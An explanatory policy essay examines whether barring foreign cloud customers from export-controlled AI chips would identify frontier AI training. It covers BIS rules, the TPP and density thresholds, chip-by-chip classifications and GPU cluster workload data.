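# Restricting foreign cloud access to export-barred chips as a way of identifying AI training

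## Why renting a chip was treated differently from buying one

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export rules, requires a licence to ship the most powerful chips there. Whether it grants one varies by chip and by date. For several years, though, a Chinese company could rent the same chips over the internet from a data centre in Malaysia or Virginia without anyone needing a licence, under the usual reading of the rules.

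Proposals to close this gap differ in how they identify the rentals that matter. One would end foreign customers' cloud access to barred chips, which US rules keep out of China and similar destinations without a licence, but leave their access to other chips unchanged. Its value depends on how well the type of chip a customer rents indicates that the customer is training a frontier AI model, one that takes about as much computation to train as the largest models of its time.

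### What a customer rents

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does thousands of simple calculations at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw video-game images, a job that splits easily into many small calculations. Neural networks need much the same arithmetic (mostly multiplying large tables of numbers), so Nvidia and its rivals now sell GPUs made for data centres, with fast memory and links that let thousands of chips work on one problem. A central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip in every computer, does fewer calculations at once but is better at varied work such as running a database.

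A cloud provider buys servers, installs them in a data centre and rents out their use. Under infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer chooses a type of machine, logs in from anywhere, loads its own software and data, and pays by the hour or for a reserved term. The customer receives the results, while the chip stays in the data centre. Noah Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia on contracts of five to seven years, longer than an AI chip usually remains the best on the market.

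Much of what people do in the cloud doesn't require a GPU. Storage services need disks, web hosts need CPUs to answer page requests, and streaming services mostly send copies of finished video files to viewers, so their main expense is network capacity.

To train an AI model, the developer's software runs a batch of examples through the model, measures the error, slightly adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output), and repeats until the results stop improving or the budget runs out. For a large model, thousands of GPUs work on this single task for weeks or months, constantly exchanging updates. Inference, which means running a finished model to produce answers, takes a tiny fraction of that computation per request, and separate machines can handle separate requests. But inference commonly runs on the same GPUs as training, and a popular model may occupy a great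 many of them.

The size of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, or FLOP:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × seconds

An Nvidia H100, a barred GPU, performs at most about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, based on its legal rating in the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, so this example assumes they achieve 40 percent of that peak. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 H100s performs roughly 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, called for rules requiring US cloud providers to report foreign customers' training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Heim and Egan supported that threshold as a starting point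 in their comment to BIS, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (2023). The cluster would take a little under ten months to reach it.

Chip type directly determines only the peak speed. It also affects how much of that speed is achieved in practice, since better chips tend to come with better links, but a customer with slower chips can rent more of them or run them for longer. In 2023, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University raised the objection that Chinese companies might match the aggregate performance of controlled chips by buying or renting enough uncontrolled ones.

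### Why computing power was not an export

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules for civilian goods with military uses, are organised around items. Under BIS's *Part 734*, they cover all items in the United States, US-origin items anywhere, and some foreign-made goods that contain US components or derive from US technology. A covered chip therefore remains under US jurisdiction after it reaches a data centre abroad. It needs a licence only when another provision requires one, and the provisions for chips applied to exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country.

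BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* opens its definition of an export with "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States". The word "transmission" means the rules had never covered only physical goods. Emailing a controlled design abroad is an export, and so is showing it to a foreign engineer in California. But the rules had no category for someone abroad using a machine that stays where it is.

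BIS took up that case after a company wrote to it in October 2008 about customers who stored data or ran programs on remote computers. The company said it could not see what applications they were running. BIS (2009) replied that providing computing capacity was a service outside the EAR because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". It followed that the provider was not the exporter of any results the customer downloaded, since the customer got the main benefit of them, and that it did not have to ask the customer's nationality. Sending the customer controlled software or a controlled manual would still be an export.

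The opinion left one restriction on the service itself. A "US person" (a citizen, a permanent resident, a US company or anyone in the country) still needed a licence for work that they knew would directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons activities, whether the work involved goods or services.

BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) extended the reasoning to software. A foreign user who runs a program on a US server sends data in and receives processed data back, but the program stays on the server, so nobody has exported it. The law firm Latham & Watkins writes in a client alert, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), that the 2014 opinion allowed online software services to grow quickly without each customer interaction becoming a potential export. The firm also notes that BIS wrote these opinions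 for specific facts and never meant them as a complete set of rules for the cloud.

In 2009, BIS was answering a question about general computing, not deciding that Chinese companies should be free to train large AI models on American chips. Its answer took on new significance thirteen years later, when the agency began to restrict GPUs.

Meanwhile, the rules for buyers got tighter. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to supply these chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, even if the company operates elsewhere. An exporter would need a licence to sell a barred GPU to a Chinese firm's Malaysian subsidiary, but on the common reading of the rules the subsidiary could rent one from a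 nearby data centre.

The general principle that providing computing power is not by itself an export was much better established than its application to any particular rental. Tan, writing in May 2026, calls such rentals "perfectly legal". But according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS now maintains that the 2023 rule already required a licence where a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. The law firm itself describes the earlier position on third-country data centres as "less settled".

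If the aim is control, the old arrangement was somewhat backwards, because Washington was stricter about sales, which it could supervise only once, than about rentals. Heim and Egan find that a seller has almost no control over a chip after the sale, since the buyer can pass it on or put it to any use. A cloud provider can verify who the customer is throughout the contract, knows how much computing the customer uses because it bills for it, and can cut off access at any moment. Heim and Egan wanted identity checks on the largest users and restrictions on specific companies of concern rather than a blanket ban on rentals, which they feared would push customers towards less regulated countries.

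### Third countries and the United States

The location of the data centre matters a good deal to what BIS can do about a rental.

Putting American chips in a data centre in Indonesia, for example, requires exporting them. If that export needs a licence, BIS can attach conditions to it, including on who may later use the chips remotely. Tan notes that BIS had this authority over foreign data centres but historically chose not to use it, probably because officials did not yet see remote access as an imminent threat.

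Restricting who can access an exported computer is an old technique. The 2009 opinion discusses a licence exception that barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from physical or "computational" access to exported computers. BIS confirmed that this condition could still bind a cloud provider that acquired such a computer. A January 2026 rule on chip sales to China (Federal Register, 2026) requires the recipient to screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

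BIS also held in the opinion that the access condition did not apply where a provider pooled many machines and no one could tell which of them a given user was on. GPU rental mostly doesn't work this way, because customers choose and pay for a particular model of GPU, so the provider knows which chip each of them has. If it did, that would be a serious problem for any rule based on chip type.

When a US supplier sells a chip to a data centre in the United States, the chip crosses no border, so there is no export and no export licence to attach conditions to. This holds even if the buyer is Chinese. CSET considered the example of an Alibaba Cloud data centre in Virginia and found that export controls did not stop it from buying controlled chips. The remaining option under the existing rules was to restrict what US persons may do in support of Chinese users. CSET thought BIS arguably had the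 statutory authority to do this, but doubted that it would achieve much. Liability would depend on what the provider's staff knew, providers had no duty to collect the relevant information, and foreign cloud companies could take Americans off their China sales teams.

Tan argues for restricting rentals in third countries and in the US together, because restricting only third-country rentals would encourage Chinese firms to turn to US data centres. The BIS rule that took effect in November 2026 covers only data centres abroad. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give BIS authority over both, has not become law.

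### Sorting rentals by chip

The next problem Tan raises is how broad a restriction on cloud access should be. Policymakers probably don't want to stop a foreign company from streaming films, storing files or using office software on American clouds, because that would cost US providers revenue and annoy friendly governments without improving security. But if the rule depends on what the customer is doing, the provider has to distinguish low-risk commercial jobs from high-risk training runs. Providers generally say they don't monitor customers' workloads, partly for privacy, although Tan writes that they have the technical means to do so.

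Filtering by chip type is one way to avoid that judgement. Tan suggests that providers could deny foreign customers access to barred chips, such as GPUs more powerful than everyday services like file storage or video streaming need. The provider would check which machine the customer wants without having to ask why. Tan mentions this in a single sentence, as one of several ways to comply, and gives no figures for how much computing those services need.

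With the filter, the provider would not have to work out whether a customer is training AI, but it would still have to establish who the customer is. That can be hard when shell companies hide ownership and virtual private networks disguise a user's location. A government could avoid this problem by cutting off every foreign customer from barred chips, but doing so would cause much more commercial and diplomatic damage.

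The idea assumes that ordinary cloud services do not need barred chips and that frontier training does. Heim and Egan give the first assumption some support. They judge that activity without cutting-edge AI chips likely makes up most cloud use and is of little concern for the development of dangerous models. This estimate is plausible but has no data behind it. Even if it is right, we cannot infer from it what share of the customers who do use barred chips are training frontier models, which could be nearly all of them or hardly any.

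Two kinds of error show how far the assumptions fail. A false positive is a harmless workload that the filter restricts, such as a hospital's image-analysis software running on a barred GPU. A false negative is a frontier training run that the filter lets through, for instance because the developer used a large number of permitted chips. "Harmless" here means only that the workload is not frontier training. A government may also want to keep an adversary from running finished models for intelligence analysis, and a filter that happened to block this would be useful, but that benefit is separate from identifying training.

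How accurate the filter looks depends on whether customers or chips are counted. Suppose, hypothetically, that there are 1,000 foreign customers. Of these, 900 rent ordinary machines for storage and web hosting, 97 rent barred chips for harmless work, two train frontier models on barred chips, and one trains a frontier model on permitted chips. The filter wrongly restricts the 97 harmless users of barred chips (false positives) and misses the developer using permitted chips (a false negative). It leaves 90 percent of harmless customers unrestricted, but 98 percent of the customers it restricts are harmless. If each harmless user of barred chips rents 100 of them and each of the two restricted frontier developers rents 10,000, only about a third of the restricted chips were being used for harmless work.

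## What the legal chip thresholds measure

The number of harmless customers a filter would restrict depends on where the law draws the line between barred and permitted chips. The Commerce Control List, the US catalogue of goods that may need an export licence, sets that line. Entry 3A090 covers chips and entry 4A090 covers computers that contain them. Both entries classify chips by theoretical peak performance and, in some cases, by the market the maker intended, but not by what people run on them.

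### How BIS scores a chip

The main measure is total processing performance, or TPP. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a February correction that reprints the whole 3A090 entry, gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

"Mac" stands for multiply-accumulate, which means multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. MacTOPS is how many trillions of these steps a chip could theoretically perform each second. Datasheets usually count each step as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. The formula's result is therefore usually the datasheet rate multiplied by the bit length, which is the number of binary digits in each input.

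Nvidia's datasheet lists the fastest version of the H100 at about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The chip is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which leaves the TPP almost unchanged. If different bit lengths give different TPPs, the highest one counts. Nvidia also advertises doubled rates for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros, but BIS counts only the ordinary "dense" rate. Using the sparse rate by mistake would give the H100 a TPP of more than 31,000.

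The other measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres. The area includes only logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculations) with non-planar transistors, which have a raised design that leading factories adopted in the 2010s. The H100's die is 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.4.

The entry sets two levels of control:

- **3A090.a** covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.
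- **3A090.b** covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

The density limits make it harder to avoid the controls by dividing the same silicon into smaller chips. Without them, a manufacturer could replace one chip rated at 4,800 with three or four rated a little lower and export them freely. A chip rated at exactly 4,800 on a die of 811 square millimetres, almost the size of the H100's, would have a density of 5.92. The density test in 3A090.a therefore covers smaller chips that deliver as much performance per square millimetre as a very large chip at the limit.

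Chips that their makers neither design nor market for data centres are exempt from both paragraphs unless their TPP reaches 4,800. A gaming card that reaches that level needs a licence in principle, but the exporter can use a licence exception instead of applying for one. The same exception covers data-centre chips in 3A090.b. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, a law firm's summary of the 2023 rules, describes a "gray zone" of chips that exporters must notify BIS about before exporting and that BIS may restrict later.

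BIS takes a chip's performance from the highest figure its manufacturer claims, so a cloud provider could look up every machine in its catalogue in an afternoon. This works less well for chips from little-known designers. In the January 2025 rule of the same title, BIS warned that a designer might understate a chip's performance to the factory making it. It therefore told factories to presume that an advanced chip falls under 3A090.a unless, for example, an approved designer vouches for its score or an approved packaging company confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The November 2026 rule narrows these exceptions, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Understated performance would rarely be a problem for a provider that rents out Nvidia chips.

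The thresholds date from October 2023 and appear to be still in force. BIS amended the entry in April 2026 to move a deadline for chip designers (BIS, 2026). *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026), the rule that took effect on 19 November, lists no new performance thresholds among its main changes, which concern data centres, licence destinations, chip factories and the repeal of a Biden-era licensing scheme. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) likewise describes the new rule as applying to the items in 3A090 and 4A090.

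### Twelve chips that clouds rent

The table applies these definitions to twelve Nvidia chips. The TPP figures use peak dense rates from published specifications, and the densities for the H20 and B200 are approximate.

| Chip | TPP | Density | Main marketed uses | Position under 3A090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T4 | 1,040 | 1.9 | Inference, video, virtual desktops | Not covered |
| V100 | 2,000 | 2.5 | AI training, scientific computing | Not covered |
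| A10 | 2,000 | 3.18 | Graphics, virtual desktops, inference | Not covered |
| H20 | 2,370 | 2.9 | AI inference and training in China | Not covered, but BIS required a licence by letter from April 2025 |
| L4 | 1,940 | 6.6 | Video, inference, graphics | Barred (.a) |
| L40 | 2,900 | 4.8 | 3D rendering, virtual workstations | Barred (.b), exception available |
| RTX 4090 | 5,290 | 8.7 | Gaming, video editing | Barred (.a), exception available |
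| L40S | 5,860 | 9.6 | Inference, graphics, small-scale training | Barred (.a) |
| A100 | 4,990 | 6.0 | AI training and inference, data analysis | Barred (.a) |
| H100 | 15,800 | 19.4 | AI training and inference | Barred (.a) |
| H200 | 15,800 | 19.4 | AI training and inference | Barred (.a) |
| B200 | 36,000 | 22 | AI training and inference | Barred (.a) |

The L4 is a barred chip that streaming companies can use, and Nvidia markets it for video. It draws about 72 watts, less than many desktop processors, and fits in an ordinary server. Its TPP is well under half of 4,800, but its die is only about 295 square millimetres, so its density is 6.6, which is high enough to put it under 3A090.a. It is useful to a video service because it has separate units for compressing and decompressing video, which TPP doesn't count. It is barred because of the circuits for AI arithmetic on the same die, which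 a customer who only converts video may never use.

This doesn't show that video services *need* barred chips. The T4 does much of the same work and anyone can export it, though it is slower and cannot encode AV1, a newer video format that takes less bandwidth. The A10 is also permitted. So under the filter, a foreign video company could still use older, less efficient machines. But the premise that ordinary services don't use barred chips, and that the filter would therefore barely affect them, looks wrong from the L4 alone. Nvidia sells half of the eight barred chips in the table largely for graphics, video or games.

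Some classifications depend on small differences in die size or on the market a chip is sold to. The A10 misses 3A090.b because its density is 3.18 and the limit is 3.2. If its die were about four square millimetres smaller and its performance the same, exporters would have to notify BIS before sending it to China. The RTX 4070, a mid-range gaming card, uses the same design of die as the L4 and scores about 1,860, with a density of 6.3. It would also fall under 3A090.a on those figures, but it is excluded because Nvidia sells it to gamers.

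The ranking is also a poor guide to which chips are good for training. The permitted H20 is a better training chip than the barred L4 on practically every measure that matters, including TPP. Matching the peak arithmetic of one H100 takes seven H20s or a little over eight L4s. The H20 has four times the L4's memory and can exchange data with neighbouring chips at up to 900 gigabytes a second, while L4s have no direct high-speed links to one another. A developer would need more than 80,000 L4s to match the peak arithmetic of the 10,000 H100s in the earlier example, and would get far less performance from them in practice.

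The H20 stays under the limits because its density is low. Nvidia built it on the large H100 design and switched off much of the arithmetic capacity, but the idle silicon still counts towards the area. The L4 has a higher density because it uses nearly all of a small die.

The entry covers any type of processor that reaches the thresholds, including the tensor processing units (TPUs) that Google designs and rents out through its own cloud. Google lists the TPU v5p at 459 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which is a TPP of about 7,300. A filter that applied the legal definition would therefore include the TPU v5p, which a list of Nvidia models would miss.

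### How the line has moved

BIS's first test, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), covered a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 on much the same performance scale and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The A100 met both conditions. Nvidia responded with the A800, an A100 with its links cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, and then with the H800, an H100 with its links also slowed. Both did AI arithmetic as fast as the original chips.

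A cloud filter tied to that test would have let the H800 through, which is a serious failure, but it would have left the L4, the L40 and the RTX 4090 alone because none of them has fast links. Of the conditions in any version of the test, the link condition arguably came closest to identifying large-scale training, which depends on fast links, unlike video conversion. But it was also easy to design around.

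In October 2023, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the test with the present .a and .b paragraphs. BIS later explained that it had learned of other chips with "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those it already controlled. According to Mondaq, performance density replaced interconnect speed, and the licence requirement spread to 43 countries. The A800, H800, L4, L40S and RTX 4090 all became barred chips. The change closed a large gap in what a filter based on the thresholds would catch, but it also restricted a good deal of graphics and video hardware.

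Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new limits. The chip is weak at arithmetic, which TPP measures, but it reads from memory at about 4,000 gigabytes a second, against 3,350 for the H100. Memory speed matters a great deal for inference, because a language model has to read its parameters from memory repeatedly as it produces an answer.

In April 2025, Nvidia told investors that the US government now required a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government imposed the requirement by notifying Nvidia directly, without changing the published thresholds, so the H20 still fell below them. In July the government said it would grant licences after all, and in August it began to do so. A filter tied to the published thresholds would have allowed the H20 throughout. If the filter covered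 any chip that needed a licence, it would have included the H20 from April onwards, because the chip still needed a licence after the reversal.

Until January 2026, BIS reviewed applications to sell the H200 to China under a presumption of denial, meaning it expected to refuse them. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) switched to case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well below both limits, with a TPP of 15,800 and bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. AMD's closest equivalent, the MI325X, is just below the TPP limit, at about 20,900. The B200 exceeds both limits.

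The exporter must meet many conditions, several of which concern American supply more than the buyer's plans. It must certify that the sale will not delay orders from US customers, and the volume of a product it ships to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume shipped to US customers. An independent US laboratory must test a sample of the chips to check the manufacturer's claimed performance. Applicants must also list any remote users from China and seven other places. BIS expected the change to bring in about 100 more applications a year.

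In December 2026, the journalist Maggie Eastland reported that Nvidia had told investors it no longer sold licensed H200s, although it had earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October. But BIS can still license H200 sales if a company applies. Congress was also preparing to pass the AI Overwatch Act, which would stop sales of chips in the B200's class to China for at least 18 months.

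### Needing a licence and being refused one

Someone drafting a filter therefore has to define "barred", and the definition determines how many of the twelve chips in the table the filter covers. If it means that a chip meets the definition in 3A090, the filter covers eight. If it means that a chip has come under any licence requirement, including one imposed by letter, the filter also covers the H20, for a total of nine. If it means that BIS would presumptively deny a licence to export the chip to China, the filter covers only the B200.

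The last version would exempt nearly all ordinary graphics and video work, but it would also let a Chinese company rent 10,000 H100s, which would defeat the purpose. The first version avoids this, but a Chinese company might get permission to buy H200s and install them in Shanghai while a cloud provider had to refuse to rent it even one. One possible reason is that BIS can attach conditions to a sale it has examined, while a filter applies to customers nobody has examined. But this difference is hard to justify if the only argument for the filter is that Chinese companies should not have these chips.

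The January 2026 licensing policy also depends on the customer's location. BIS kept the presumption of denial for sales to companies outside China that have a Chinese parent. Alibaba could apply for H200s in Hangzhou and get a case-by-case review, while an application to supply its subsidiary in Malaysia would face a presumption of denial. A provider that wanted to follow the policy exactly would need to check the chip and the customer's ownership and location, which is most of the work the filter was supposed to avoid.

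The definition in 3A090 is probably the most workable basis for a filter. Providers can look it up, it changes only when BIS publishes a rule, and it doesn't depend on negotiations between Nvidia and the White House. However, it includes the L4 and leaves out the H20.

### What the thresholds were for

BIS had a different problem in mind when it set the thresholds, so none of this means that it set them badly. It said in January 2025 that the October 2022 controls were meant to limit China's access to computing power that could help it design weapons, plan military operations and run surveillance. It also noted that chips above the thresholds were extremely difficult to make without American technology, so controlling them would hold back China's own chip industry. BIS was concerned about both developing AI models and deploying them, and the November 2026 rule similarly refers to "training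 or running" advanced models.

For those purposes, it is not a mistake to bar a chip that is only used for inference. Such a chip becomes a false positive only when someone uses the same list to identify frontier training. Since a seller loses control of a chip after the sale, it makes sense to base an export rule on the worst thing a buyer could do with it. A cloud provider can observe its customers more closely, but the thresholds don't use that information. The November rule applies a different kind of test, which adds up the TPP of all the chips made available to a customer.

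A fixed threshold also gets less selective over time. As transistors shrink, manufacturers fit more arithmetic into each square millimetre of cheap and expensive chips alike. The L4, from 2023, draws about the same power as the T4, from 2018, and does the same sort of job, but it has nearly twice the TPP and more than three times the density. That increase was enough to turn Nvidia's standard chip for video and light inference into a barred one. Among gaming cards, TPP rose from about 2,300 in the RTX 3090 of 2020 to about 5,300 in the RTX 4090 of 2022 and about 6,700 in the RTX 5090 of 2025. To stay in the Chinese market, Nvidia made a version of the 4090 with a TPP just under 4,800.

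Once nearly every new data-centre chip has a density above 5.92, the only limit that still has much effect is the minimum TPP of 1,600. That was about a tenth of an H100's TPP when BIS adopted the limit in 2023. It is less than a twentieth of a B200's, and Nvidia now sells the still faster Vera Rubin, as Eastland notes. As the most powerful chips get further above the threshold and more ordinary chips pass it, a growing share of what a filter catches will have little to do with the frontier.

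To keep a cloud filter from catching video work, BIS could raise the thresholds as chips improve, but the same thresholds also determine which chips Chinese companies can buy. Raising them enough to allow rentals of the L4's successors for video work would also allow those chips to be sold to China, unless BIS set a separate threshold for rentals.

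## What powerful cloud chips are used for besides training

The thresholds bar some chips that suit video or graphics better than training. How many harmless customers this affects depends on what people run on barred chips, and no large commercial cloud publishes that. The closest substitutes are job-scheduling logs from clusters that many users share inside one company or university. These logs record which GPUs each user asked for and for how long, and the clusters' owners sometimes release them for research.

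### Logs from shared clusters

The largest published log comes from Alibaba. *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers six months of 2025 on a cluster of 155,410 GPUs, where 81 of the company's departments ran 14 million jobs. Online inference, which answers live user requests, made up 54.6 percent of the workload. Offline inference, such as running a model over a stored dataset, made up 21.6 percent, training 19.5 percent and interactive development 3.4 percent.

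It isn't clear whether these are shares of jobs or of GPU time. Meiyi Li's *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (2026) used the same log to model the jobs' electricity use, and attributed about a third of it to high-priority training and offline inference. Nearly all offline inference ran at low priority, so that third must be mostly training. The model can overstate the power used by training GPUs by 15 to 45 percent. Either way, most of the cluster was doing something other than training.

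None of the training in the log was at the frontier, because the log leaves out the initial training of very large models, which usually happens on separate clusters. The largest generative AI job used more than 2,000 GPUs and over 800,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one GPU reserved for an hour). Even on H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed, 800,000 GPU-hours is only about 1 percent of 10²⁶ operations. A chip-type filter would therefore have been wrong about practically every job in the log that ran on a barred chip.

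At most 6 percent of the GPUs in the log were A100s, H800s or other barred Nvidia models. Another 35 percent were A10s, H20s and L20s (the L20 is a chip that Nvidia designed for China), which fall below the export thresholds. Most of the rest came from manufacturers that Li and colleagues do not name, so their legal status is unknown. Low-priority jobs took 69 percent of the GPU-hours on the H800s, and across the cluster such jobs were overwhelmingly offline inference. The fastest Nvidia chips in the log therefore probably spent most of their time running finished models. But there were so few H800s that a small amount of low-priority training could have accounted for those hours.

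Barred chips are more common in the log of 500,000 shared-cluster jobs used in *OmniPilot* (2026), a study of how to choose GPUs for inference. Requests for a single H100 made up 43 percent of demand, and requests for a single A100 another 38 percent. One H100 would need about 8,000 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so about four out of five requests were not for frontier training.

Much of the work on university GPUs isn't mainly about AI. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) covers 7,399 jobs run over ten days on one university's GPU cluster. Chemists reserved 38.2 percent of the GPU time, chemical and biological engineers 22.7 percent, mechanical engineers 11.6 percent and computer scientists only 4.9 percent. Some of the chemists were presumably training neural networks, but not large language models. Universities are an imperfect guide to commercial rentals, though. *The Energy Cost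 of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026), based on another academic cluster, notes that many commercial deployments specialise in either training or serving models, while academic ones run a mix of workloads.

The best record of a specialised cluster is from 2023 and is now dated. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) covers six months at Acme, the data centre where the Shanghai AI Laboratory developed language models on two clusters with 4,704 A100s in total. On the Kalos cluster, pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text) was 3.2 percent of jobs but took 94.0 percent of GPU time. Evaluation, which tests partly trained models, was 92.9 percent of jobs and took 0.8 percent of GPU time. On the Seren cluster, pretraining was 0.9 percent of jobs and took 69.5 percent of GPU time. The laboratory served its finished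 models from a separate cluster.

If Acme were typical, most time on barred chips would go to training large models. But if all of Kalos's A100s ran for six months at 40 percent of peak, they would perform only about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, a twentieth of the 10²⁶ threshold. Although frontier models took less compute to train in 2023, a cluster can spend nearly all its time on pretraining and still not train anything that would count as a frontier model today.

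Older logs are of little use for assessing the filter because they come from hardware that predates the chips it would restrict. Microsoft's Philly log covers 113,000 jobs on 2,490 GPUs in 2017. SenseTime's Helios log covers 3.36 million jobs on 6,416 GPUs in 2020, and Alibaba's PAI log from the same year covers 1.26 million jobs on 6,742. None of them includes a chip newer than the T4 or V100, both of which are still permitted. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology also released more than two terabytes of monitoring data from its Supercloud system. In *The MIT Supercloud Dataset*, Samsi, Weiss and colleagues (2021) hoped the data would help detect policy violations, among other things. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) labels 3,430 of the jobs, but every labeled job runs one of ten neural networks, so the labels can't be used to work out how much of the system's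 time went to training.

A reserved GPU may also be idle. Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters*, examined 40 million execution records from the 2025 Alibaba log and found that 52.7 percent never reached the point where the job could start computing. That is a share of records, not hours, but it is a reason to be careful about treating billed hours as hours of computing.

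### How AI companies divide their computing

Companies that train frontier models also use many of their chips for other work. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. Its computing that year was split roughly evenly between inference and research and development (R&D), which includes training. In 2024, inference was closer to a quarter. Epoch AI cites press reports that OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference that year, and estimates that it spent about $5 billion on R&D computing. For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI uses press reports to give a figure of $4.1 billion for training models and to estimate $2.7 billion for inference.

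AI developers use most of their R&D computing for work other than the final training runs that produce released models. They test ideas at small scale, generate artificial training data and train models that they never release. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that final runs made up 9.6 percent of R&D computing costs for OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 percent for Z.ai and 22.6 percent for MiniMax. The last two are Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. The MiniMax figure is uncertain because about 40 percent of its final-run total comes from a single video model that could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Final runs also keep chips busier than experiments do, so their share of the computation is probably somewhat higher than their share of the spending.

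If OpenAI's ratio was the same in 2025, final training runs used about 5 percent of all its computing. The share may have been lower, because Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expected its R&D computing costs to reach about $9 billion that year, while GPT-5 had a smaller final run than GPT-4.5.

Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half of global AI computing power at the end of 2025, with OpenAI using 10 to 15 percent. If all five divided their computing as OpenAI did, their final training runs would have used less than 2.5 percent of that global computing power. This figure leaves out Chinese developers, but they would have to be enormous to change it much.

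It is debatable whether experiments should count as harmless. They aren't frontier training runs, so strictly speaking the filter makes a mistake when it blocks them. But a developer who couldn't run any experiments would have a much harder time planning a frontier run, so a government that wanted to prevent the run would have little reason to regret blocking them. For that purpose, all of a frontier developer's R&D is a reasonable target. R&D makes up about half of OpenAI's computing, compared with a twentieth for frontier training runs alone.

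Inference is also a large part of training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the trainer adjusts the model to make successful behaviour more likely. Producing the attempts is inference. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers pretrained it on 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for 21.9 days, then ran reinforcement learning on about 10,500 for roughly four weeks. During the second stage, 3.9 to 5.4 GPUs ran the model for every GPU that updated it. If all the chips were in use throughout, inference took more than half of the GPU-hours across both stages. Much of what a company reports spending on "training" may therefore have paid for inference.

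### Which work needs a barred chip

Very little harmless work strictly requires a barred chip. Other chips can do the rest, though some of it would take longer or cost more.

Inference often leaves most of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. In the Alibaba log, the median online-inference task kept only 6 percent of its GPU's processing units busy. But a chatbot's model has to fit in memory. One with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, which requires eight H200s or eleven H20s. The H20 would be a good permitted choice, and about 71 percent of the work on Alibaba's H20s was generative AI. But Nvidia made it for China, so a cloud in Frankfurt probably doesn't stock it. The other permitted chips in the earlier table have 16 to 32 gigabytes each, so they are impractical for the largest models.

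Chips that are not export-barred can run smaller models, which are popular. Models with up to 30 billion parameters used 60.9 percent of the GPU-hours in Alibaba's online jobs running Qwen, the company's family of language models, while those above 100 billion used 4.1 percent. A foreign business running a small customer-service model could therefore do without barred chips, but one serving a very large model would, in practice, need them.

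Fine-tuning, which further trains an existing model for a particular purpose, would mostly just be slower on permitted chips. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports using about 53,000 H200-hours to adapt a model to Indian languages, not counting tests and discarded runs. The cluster of 10,000 H100s from the earlier example could do the same arithmetic in under six hours. At equal efficiency, 1,000 permitted V100s would take about two and a half weeks, which is tolerable, although their smaller memory would cause further difficulty. On a much smaller scale, *Tracing the Evolution of Oracle Bone Characters Across Three Millennia* (2026) reports training a model of ancient Chinese writing on two H100s in 18 hours, which might take six days on two V100s.

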